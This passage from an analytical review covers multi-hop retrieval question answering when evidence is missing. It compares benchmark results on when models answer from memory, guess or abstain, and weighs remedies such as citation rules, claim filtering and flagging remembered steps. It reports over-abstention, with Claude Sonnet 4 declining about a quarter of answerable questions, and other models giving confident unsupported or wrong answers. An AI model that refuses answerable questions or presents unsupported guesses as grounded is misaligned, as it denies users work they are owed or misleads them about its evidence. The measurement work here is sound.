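On Family, the middle column barely changes because many questions have several right answers. A system asked for someone's brother can name another brother who is still in the graph. GoG rarely inferred the deleted fact (last column). Its prompts assume real names, so this tests what it can do without memory rather than its usual performance.

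Systems trained on BRINK's questions coped better with deleted facts than systems that only prompt a model. Under a lenient scoring rule, the deletions lowered the score of RoG, which is trained, from 69.5% to 63.0%, and that of PoG, which is not, from 57.6% to 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs teaches a system to use indirect paths. But they split the questions at random, so the same rule can underlie both training and test questions, and RoG may have learned particular rules. PoG did better than RoG on the simplest kind of rule (if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling). A third system, G-Retriever, scored about equally badly with and without the deletions because it selects facts by similarity of wording and retrieves many irrelevant ones.

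About 70% of failures occurred because the system never retrieved a path that implied the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved such a path but the model still answered incorrectly. One system retrieved the fact that Ian Holm's spouse was Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage" when asked for his spouse. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), which describes a system for recovering missing paths, also attributes most of that system's remaining errors to retrieval.

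The effect of a missing fact also depends on how close it is to the answer. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 30% of the facts supplied with each question and varied which ones. Scores fell most when the missing facts were next to the answer. Removing facts near the question's starting point often made no difference and sometimes helped. This partly follows from the design, because removing the facts next to an answer can remove its name from the prompt. The experiment also doesn't guarantee, as BRINK does, that the remaining facts imply the answer.

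BRINK counts any answer that matches its key as a success, however the model reached it. This does little harm when numbers replace names, because a right answer must then be an inference or a lucky guess. But if the names are real, the model may also recall the answer from memory, and BRINK gives recall the same credit as inference.

### Wikipedia pages with the next name hidden

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can search for missing facts themselves. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that give no hint of the reasoning path. One example is "Who is Kane Cornes's father?" The model searches a copy of Wikipedia that hides the direct answer, so it has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and that Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes. A conventional multi-hop question might state this path by asking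 for the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes.

A model can find each name on this path only by visiting the page before it, so the record of visited pages shows which hops the model found. For any hop it missed, the researchers test its memory with a fill-in-the-blank question, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". A model has "sufficient knowledge" if it found or remembered every hop, or if a judge can answer the question from other pages the model visited.

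This lets the researchers score using evidence and refusing separately from finding it:

$$F1_{\text{use}} = \frac{2 \times \text{right answers with sufficient knowledge}}{\text{questions with sufficient knowledge} + \text{all answers given}}$$

$$F1_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{2 \times \text{refusals without sufficient knowledge}}{\text{questions without sufficient knowledge} + \text{all refusals}}$$

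| Model | Right answers | Sufficient knowledge | Use score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 74.0% | 48.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 65.5% | 24.7% | 10.9% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% |

These percentages hide what the models did when they lacked a fact, but the underlying counts can be worked out. GPT-5 lacked sufficient knowledge on 42 questions. Its refusal score of 8.89% equals $2 \times 2 / (42 + 3)$, which means that it refused three questions, two of them with good reason. Only one set of whole numbers fits all four of each model's scores, and it gives these results for the questions on which the model lacked sufficient knowledge:

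| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 58 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 13 | 27 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 52 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52 | 14 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 19 | 45 | 5 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 91 | 9 | 24 | 58 |

o3-Pro answered half of these questions correctly, not far below the 58% it managed when it did have sufficient knowledge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two rates were almost the same, at 28% and 29%. The label therefore misses much of what some models know. A model can remember that Graham Cornes is Kane's father without knowing who Chad's stepmother is, so it can fail the fill-in-the-blank questions and still give the right answer. Song and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from memory, but they checked this only with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

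The refusal score can also mislead. Doubao-1.6-Flash has the highest score of the 25 models in the study, but it hardly distinguished between questions it lacked the knowledge to answer and those it had enough knowledge for, refusing 64% and 61% respectively. Grok-4 distinguished somewhat better, refusing 37% and 20%.

In WebDetective, a right answer given without sufficient knowledge raises the model's share of right answers but lowers the other two scores, because the model should have refused. A further measure, the Search Score, gives credit for such an answer if the model searched and took no more steps than the reference path. By definition, the Search Score can't be lower than the share of questions with sufficient knowledge, but for DeepSeek-V3.1 the published Search Score is 56.5% and the published share is 61.5%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

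### Sufficient context

An earlier study, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), set a stricter standard for evidence, which excludes anything the model remembers. It defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. For a multi-hop question, the context must support every link. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. Applying the definition does not require knowing the true answer, and a passage that supports a false answer can count as sufficient.

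The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and found the context insufficient for 52. The models responded to those 52 as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |

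The test has so few questions that 9.6% is only five right answers. Still, every model withheld an answer at least half the time, far more often than GPT-5 or o3-Pro did in WebDetective. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the models in WebDetective could search and its definition of sufficient knowledge includes what a model remembers.

Correct answers despite insufficient context were much more common on larger datasets. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each context was sufficient, and its labels were 93% accurate on the hand-labelled questions. When the context was labelled insufficient, GPT-4o still answered 61.4% of MuSiQue questions and 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 40.4% and 38.3% correctly.

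The MuSiQue figures probably overstate the role of memory. Gemini judged 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, even though the researchers used the version of MuSiQue that includes a supporting paragraph for each hop of every question. They cut long contexts to 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference. Gemini may have mislabelled some contexts, or judged that the paragraphs left too much to infer. Some of the "insufficient" contexts may therefore have contained all the evidence GPT-4o needed.

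Other right answers did depend on memory. One question asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the model has to supply the role from memory. Joren and colleagues think that most right answers with insufficient context came from facts the models already knew. Models also correctly answered some questions that they had got wrong without documents, which is consistent with combining the retrieved text with remembered facts. But a model has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly, and a passage can also help by clarifying an ambiguous question.

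The study treats "right" as a separate outcome from "withheld" and "wrong", so a right answer without evidence counts as a success. It describes the ideal model as one that answers whenever the context and its own memory together provide enough information.

Documents also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, because documents often supply the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later summary of the work, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The gap may overstate how much partial evidence encourages confident errors, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. Testing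 Gemma on the same questions with no context and then with insufficient context would be a fairer comparison.

### Newer models that abstain too much

Later tests show large differences between models of similar age. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining, but it also abstained on an average of 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. GPT-5 did so on 6.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.6%.

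*KGHaluBench* (2026) gives models no evidence, so they can only answer from memory or abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini both declined about half of the questions. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%. As a result, Llama gave wrong descriptions for only 30.0% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

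None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still answer as freely as GPT-5 did.

### Evidence that was available but went unused

A fact can also be missing from the prompt because the system never searches for it, even though the passage is in the collection. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. One of its questions asks who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. But the search system found a passage about William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and searched for Nell's wife instead, although the collection contained the passage about Douglass's marriage.

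The researchers could not prove that a passage was impossible to retrieve, because nobody can try every possible query. Instead, they had the system keep a list of the sub-questions it had yet to answer and search for those, without changing the search tools or the collection. Any passage the system found after this change must have been retrievable before it. They tested both versions with GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MuSiQue questions.

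| Cause of the wrong answer | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 |
| Disagreement between two graders | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

The list clearly recovered some evidence, but the drop from 382 to 234 may overstate how much. If the system marks a sub-question as answered before finding its passage, Wei and colleagues count a reasoning error rather than a missing passage. The version without the list doesn't mark sub-questions, so the same mistake counts as a missing passage. If all 138 reasoning errors with the list were premature marks, 372 wrong answers would lack a passage, only ten fewer than without the list. A missing passage can also go uncounted when the system abstains, because the researchers assign the abstention label first.

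The explanation for a remembered step depends on whether the passage containing the needed fact was in the prompt. If it was missing, the model had to recall, infer or guess the fact, and a better query could have retrieved the passage. If it was there, the model misread it, ignored it or relied on memory instead, and more searching would not help.

Models sometimes fail even when they have the evidence they need. In the version without the list, all 52 reasoning errors occurred after the system had retrieved every supporting passage. In the study by Joren and colleagues, GPT-4o with sufficient context was wrong on 12.7% of the hand-labelled questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14.3%. But none of these errors shows that memory displaced the evidence, because only altering the passages could establish that.

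Song and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant search results caused wrong answers. When a model with sufficient knowledge answered wrongly, they asked again with only the useful pages it had visited. If it then answered correctly, the irrelevant material had probably interfered. If it still failed, it had not combined the useful pages with what it remembered. Averaged over all the models, failures to combine the two were more common by about ten percentage points, though for GPT-5 interference from irrelevant material was more common.

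Wei and colleagues examined only wrong answers. They counted a right answer as a success even if a passage was missing, so their figures don't measure how often the system completed a chain correctly from memory. Such cases could make up a noticeable share of its successes, since GPT-4o-mini answered 10.1% of the questions correctly without any retrieval.

### Whether a right answer without evidence is a success

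*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the strictest scoring rule. It asks models 100 questions with an empty context and counts every answer as a hallucination, even if it is correct. This is a reasonable test of whether a model follows an instruction to answer only from evidence, but it is unsuitable as a measure of truthfulness because it penalises correct answers from memory, such as the capital of Spain.

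The case for counting correct but unsupported answers as successes is strongest where the documents are incomplete. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) studied systems that fill in facts randomly deleted from a knowledge graph. Even after an exhaustive search of their text collection, they found no supporting passage for 76% to 96% of the correctly restored facts. Many true facts in a database are never stated in any single passage, so a rule that rejects every unsupported fact would reject most of the correct ones.

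But a system that accepts unsupported facts will also accept many false ones. Only 3% to 14% of the facts that GoG supplied from memory matched the deleted fact, although strict matching may have rejected some true ones. Suppose GoG fills 100 gaps and gets 10 right, 8 of them without a supporting passage. Requiring support would lose those 8 facts, while accepting everything would let in 90 errors. Most of these additions didn't affect the final answer. Kang and colleagues found that 95% to 97% of right answers did not depend on any unsupported addition. A score based only on final answers would miss the false facts that someone checking the reasoning would find.

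The better choice also depends on the cost of errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining is worth nothing. If a proportion $p$ of a model's answers are right, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

On the 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 19% of its answers were right. Answering was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than about a quarter as much harm as a right one did good. For GPT-4o, which gave 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, the limit was 1.5 times as much harm. Either model's guesses could be acceptable to a quiz player, but not to a lawyer who needs to check a source.

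Reporting whether an answer is supported separately from whether it is correct avoids judging both by one standard. WebDetective comes closest to doing this, but it counts remembered facts as sufficient knowledge, so some answers it scores as successes can't be traced to any page.

The table applies the four options to the Cervantes question when the retrieved passages do not name the capital of Spain.

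| Option | What the model does | Who measured it | Result | Right answer without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Supplies "Madrid" from memory | Joren and colleagues | GPT-4o was right on 23% of hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, including any lucky guesses | Success |
| Infer | Works out "Madrid" from passages about where the government sits | Zhou and colleagues | GoG gave the deleted answer on 16% of Family questions and 5% of FB15k-237 questions | Success, but numbers for names prevent recall |
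| Search again | Looks up the capital of Spain | Wei and colleagues | Wrong answers with the label "missing evidence" fell from 382 to 234 | Success |
| Abstain | Replies that the passages do not name the capital | Song and colleagues | GPT-5 refused 2 of the 42 questions on which it lacked sufficient knowledge | Success in the share of right answers, failure in the refusal and use scores |

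## Ways to reduce unsupported steps

Suppose the retrieved passages give only Cervantes's birthplace, and the model supplies Madrid and the Manzanares from memory. A developer who doesn't want these presented as retrieved facts can have the system ask the model to express doubt, require a document for every step, delete weakly supported claims, or search for the missing evidence. The system can also keep the remembered steps and label them as coming from memory. These methods differ in how many correct answers they lose and how much a reader can check afterwards.

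### Asking the model to express doubt

The easiest remedy is a short notice at the start of the prompt. Lathkar's version gives the number of facts supplied and the number missing, and includes an instruction to "express genuine uncertainty" about anything those facts do not verify. For the Cervantes question, the notice would state that the model has one of about three facts. The model might reply that Cervantes was born in Spain and that the river is probably the Manzanares, but that it cannot confirm the capital or the river.

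Lathkar took the number of facts from MuSiQue. A working system would have to estimate how many hops a question has and how many of those hops the retrieved passages cover.

PHC is the AUC of answer confidence for predicting that graph retrieval would do better. Lathkar reports that when one fact was supplied, the notice cut PHC from 0.656 to 0.538, well over the 0.05 change set in advance as the mark of success. But the two scores come from different models, the first from Claude Sonnet without the notice and the second from GPT-4o with it.

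| Model, prompt and measure of confidence | No facts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, ordinary prompt, wording | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o, doubt notice, wording | 0.560 | 0.538 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4o, request for a self-rating, wording | 0.644 | 0.564 | 0.529 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o, request for a self-rating, the rating itself | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.577 |

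Lathkar gives no score for GPT-4o with one supplied fact and an ordinary prompt. The nearest comparison is the PHC of 0.564 from a prompt that asked GPT-4o to rate its own confidence. PHC was 0.026 lower with the notice. That difference is below the 0.05 threshold and would be about 0.4 standard errors if the runs had used separate questions. The comparison is imperfect because asking for a rating may change how a model words its answer. With two or three supplied facts, PHC was higher with the notice than with the rating prompt.

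Lathkar acknowledges the change of model and argues that the notice would probably help Sonnet more, because GPT-4o shows less inversion to begin with. But if GPT-4o starts lower, part of the 0.118 drop comes from the change of model.

A fair test would run Sonnet with and without the notice and count correct answers and confident errors. PHC alone is a poor guide because the wording measure counts hedging phrases, which the notice prompts the model to use. If the model hedges about Madrid as readily as it would about Seville, its hedging doesn't help the reader tell a good memory from a bad one.

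### What a self-rating is worth

When given one fact, GPT-4o tended to rate its own confidence higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, on questions where graph search worked better (PHC = 0.684). Lathkar suggests running a graph search when these ratings are *high*, instead of deciding by wording.

The result doesn't show that a rating of "5 out of 5" is a sign of a wrong answer, because the labels again come from Sonnet's answers and don't record whether GPT-4o was right. GPT-4o may have rated the graph-better questions higher because they were easier than those on which both kinds of search failed, and it may have got more of them right. Measuring its accuracy at each rating would settle this. For now, a high rating is no reason to skip a further search.

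Asking a model to rate the passages instead of itself seems more promising, but it can fail in the same way. In an example from Lathkar, a model was asked for the founding year of the university where a certain person taught. The passages named the university but not the year. The model rated them 0.78 out of 1 for adequacy and answered 1876 without hedging, but the correct year was 1904. Across four datasets, adding these ratings and a check for agreement between repeated answers raised the average AUC for spotting questions that needed graph retrieval from 0.478 to 0.495, which is still no better than guessing.

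### Requiring a document for every step

A stricter system accepts an intermediate answer only if the model can cite a document for it. Kim and colleagues tested this rule on Hi-Q, their system that splits a question whenever the retrieved passages do not answer it. For the Cervantes question, the user would see either "the Manzanares" with a document cited for each of the three steps, or a message that the documents do not name the capital.

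On 634 MuSiQue questions with reliable annotations, the strict variant matched the answer key 47.6% of the time and ordinary Hi-Q 47.5%, a difference of one question. Their F1 scores were 61.7 and 61.9, respectively. The rule therefore had almost no effect on overall accuracy, although it may have made some answers right and others wrong.

The loss may be small because ordinary Hi-Q already instructs the model to answer from the passages, and because the model used, GPT-4o-mini, has limited knowledge of the answers. Without any passages, it matched the answer key on 13.1% of MuSiQue questions, 23.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 29.4% of HotpotQA.

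Without passages, GPT-5 matched the reference answer on 25.0% of MuSiQue questions. When Kim and colleagues had it rewrite sub-questions for the search, it often inserted bridge entities that no search had found. For example, it might search for the river in Madrid before any passage had named Madrid. With such a model, the rule would reject more remembered steps, including some correct ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested how often ordinary Hi-Q answers when it should not. They changed a condition in each of 50 questions so that none had an answer, and Hi-Q answered only one. It wrongly declined 11 of 100 normal questions. But the altered questions, such as one about the country where Cervantes was president, have no true answer for a model to remember. A harder test would keep the original question and delete the passage about Madrid, because the model might still remember the answer.

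A cited document also doesn't guarantee that the model took the fact from it, since a model can recall the answer and attach a citation afterward. The document may also be the right one but not contain the fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* attributes 47% of the hop-level gaps on MuSiQue to this problem. For example, a page about Spain's government could satisfy a rule that asks for a document, even if it never names the capital. Asking for the exact sentence would prevent this. However, no citation rule protects against a false source. If the collection states that Seville is the capital, the system will cite it correctly and still give the wrong answer.

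Hi-Q averages 5.7 model calls and 13.5 seconds per question, compared with 2.9 calls and 6.4 seconds for IRCoT, which alternates reasoning and searching. But Hi-Q uses about 70% fewer tokens. These figures are for ordinary Hi-Q, and the strict variant may need more calls, time or tokens.

### Deleting claims with weak support

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, let the model finish its answer and then remove claims from it. They use conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set a cut-off from examples whose outcomes are already known. The procedure has five steps:

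1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A program scores each claim $c$ by how well it matches a retrieved document $d$ that also matches the question $x$:

$$R(c) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{d}\ \text{sim}(x,d)\,\text{sim}(c,d)\right)$$

3. For each question in a calibration set, a language model labels every claim as supported or not. The program then finds the lowest cut-off that would leave only supported claims.
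4. The program sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough to cover the target share of questions, such as 95%.
5. For a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off.

Here "sim" measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Suppose the Cervantes biography has a similarity of 0.7 to the question, and similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to the claims about his birthplace, the capital and the river. Multiplying these gives the claims scores of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.21. The user sees only "Cervantes was born in Spain" if the cut-off is 0.4, and none of the claims if it is 0.6.

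For an error rate of $\alpha$, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

A 95% target therefore applies to whole answers, not to the share of supported claims within one answer. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix, so a cut-off calibrated on trivia carries no guarantee for legal questions.

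The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and to label the claims, and for labelling they gave it the correct answer as well as the passages. It could therefore mark "the river is the Manzanares" as supported even if no passage mentioned the river. As a result, the guarantee is more about whether the claims are true than whether the reader can trace each one to a passage.

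Without filtering, 55.6% to 76.0% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and dataset. With filtering set to a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% did. But most of the filtered answers were empty or nearly so, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims.

| Model and dataset, 95% target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
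|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 8.4% | 22.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 14.9% | 31.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 28.2% | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 5.2% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

HotpotQA is the only one of these datasets designed around multi-hop questions. On it, GPT-4o-mini reached 97.2% by returning no answer to about nine in ten questions, and more than a fifth of the answers it did return still had an unsupported claim. A 90% target was less drastic, keeping between 19.7% and 60.3% of claims across the six combinations.

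The small calibration set probably made the deletions worse. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per dataset and used 30 for calibration, repeating the split 100 times. With $n$ calibration questions and a target of $1-\alpha$, the standard rule takes the cut-off at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the sorted list. For 30 questions and a 95% target, that is $\lceil 29.45 \rceil = 30$, the highest cut-off. One badly scored question can therefore decide how much the program deletes from every answer.

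More calibration questions would not fix the score, which measures shared subject matter more than support. "The capital of Spain is Seville" would probably score about as high as the same sentence with Madrid. The program also treats each claim separately, so it could delete the claim that Madrid is the capital and keep the true claim that the Manzanares flows through Madrid, with nothing left to connect it to Cervantes.

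### Naming the missing fact and searching for it

A system can search for the evidence a weak step lacks instead of removing the step. In *LLMs Know What They Need*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) began by testing whether a model can identify what is missing. They gave GPT-3.5 some or all of the intermediate answers to questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, then asked whether it could answer each question and, if not, what information it still needed. When facts were missing, GPT-3.5 recognised this 95.6% of the time on average, and the information it asked for nearly always matched a remaining sub-question.

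This setup is close to Lathkar's supplied-fact experiment, except that the prompt included a question about gaps. The result suggests that a model given a confirmed fact won't necessarily complete the chain from memory, at least when asked what is missing. But the test was easier because the prompt contained no distracting passages and GPT-3.5 had less to recall than newer models do.

MIGRES turns the named gap into up to three new queries and repeats the process. On samples of 200 questions, it matched the answer key 18.6% of the time on MuSiQue and 38.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 10.5% and 27.5% for a single search. But if no passage passes its relevance filter, MIGRES prompts the model to write the missing information and then treats that text as retrieved knowledge. This fallback is parametric completion, and a remembered fact such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could enter the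 evidence as if it had been retrieved.

In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) use a small judge model to decide when to stop retrieving, separately from writing the answer. The judge reads only the question and the evidence collected so far. They trained it on labels that GPT-4o-mini assigned from the evidence alone, so that it would not count remembered facts as evidence. If something is missing, the judge fills in a short form with the type of gap, the entity and the attribute. After reading the Cervantes biography, it might enter "Spain" and "capital", and the system would add those words to its next query.

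With the same answering model and search program, S2G-RAG matched the answer key on 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 32.7% for SIM-RAG, an earlier system with a trained critic. But after four rounds, S2G-RAG answers even if its judge still detects a gap. The user may see "the Manzanares" with no warning, although the system has a record of what was missing.

Wei and colleagues made better use of such a record by adding a list of open sub-questions to a search system. The model cannot silently drop a sub-question or erase the passages it has listed as support. If the search budget runs out, the system gives a partial answer and lists the sub-questions that still lack support. For the Cervantes question, the user might read that Cervantes was born in Spain, that Spain's capital is Madrid, and that the search found nothing about the river. However, the model can mark a sub-question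 as answered too early, perhaps because "Madrid" is already in its memory.

On MuSiQue, the list raised the cost from $0.0034 to $0.0064 per question. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, but they also count 533 wrong answers out of 1,000, which would make it 46.7%. The extra $3 per 1,000 questions therefore produced either 53 or 18 more correct answers. With a different model for matching passages to queries, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%. The gain was much larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 59.8% to 74.3%, with about the same amount of retrieved text.

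Searching again for every hop is wasteful when most already have support. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* reports that repeating the search only for hops that a predictor flagged worked as well as repeating it for all of them, and used half the resources.

### Marking the remembered steps

A system can also give the full answer and show which parts have evidence behind them:

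| Step | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Where Cervantes was born | Spain | The sentence from the biography |
| Capital of that country | Madrid | No passage found; from the model's memory |
| River through that capital | The Manzanares | No passage found; from the model's memory |

This keeps the correct answer and tells the lawyer which two facts to check. The difficulty is getting the labels right. Abbas and colleagues worked out how accurate a detector of remembered claims must be to justify its warnings. If missing a remembered claim is $m$ times as bad as wrongly flagging a grounded one, flagging is worthwhile only when

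$$\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1+m}$$

where precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. If the two errors are equally bad, precision must exceed 0.5, and the best they reached was 0.45. A wrong flag only makes someone check a sound citation, so $m$ may well be higher. At $m = 3$, flagging cut the total cost of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by nothing for the 3-billion and 7-billion versions. The largest saving was 46%, at $m = 5$, and it required flagging 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims.

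Their best detectors also need the probabilities that a model assigns to its words with and without the passages, which companies with closed models generally do not provide. In the initial test, the detector was given the number to examine. When it had to scan every number in the answer, its AUC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Reporting that a step has no supporting passage is easier than establishing that it came from memory. *StepGap* (2026) describes a checker that compares each reasoning step with all the evidence gathered so far and reports a gap if the evidence does not imply the step. *GenProve* (2026) trains models to tag their sentences with the source document, the source sentence and the relation between the two. Such tools could check "no passage found" in the table above, but "from the model's memory" is a guess about how the model produced the answer.

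Checking whether a passage supports a claim can also go wrong. The text-comparison program that Abbas and colleagues tried gave Qwen2.5-7B's remembered claims a higher average support score than its grounded ones, 0.329 against 0.214. Searching the cited passage for the stated date would have worked better, because the date appeared in the passage for 96.5% of the cited grounded claims and none of the 35 remembered ones. This search is an easy first check, but it works less well for names, since a passage can mention Madrid without stating that it is the capital.

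### Correct answers lost and evidence gained

A strict rule against unsupported steps loses few correct answers when the documents contain the whole chain, as they did when Hi-Q answered MuSiQue questions. It loses more when the collection has gaps. In the chemistry test by Astaraki and colleagues, models that had failed a question without evidence still answered it correctly 49.2% of the time when their searches missed a hop. Withholding all of those answers would remove about 49 right answers for every 51 wrong ones.

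The table shows what each remedy might give the user if the first search finds only Cervantes's birthplace.

| Remedy | What the user might see | What the user can trace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt notice | "Probably the Manzanares, but I cannot confirm the capital or the river" | Nothing beyond the birthplace | Hedging on right and wrong answers alike |
| A document for every step | "The documents do not name the capital" | Every step given | Correct remembered answers |
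| Statistical filtering | "Cervantes was born in Spain", or nothing | Not guaranteed, since the labels also draw on the correct answer | Most of the claims at strict targets |
| Search for the gap | "The Manzanares", with passages found by later searches | Every step that the searches covered | More searches and model calls |
| Marked steps | "The Manzanares", with the capital and river marked as unsupported | The birthplace, plus a list of what to check | Work for the reader, and some wrong labels |

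Searching and marking work well together. The system can search for the capital and the river, cite what it finds, and mark only what it doesn't. If it finds Madrid but not the river, the lawyer has one fact to look up instead of two. A quiz player can ignore the mark, and a system that must never go beyond its documents can withhold the marked step.
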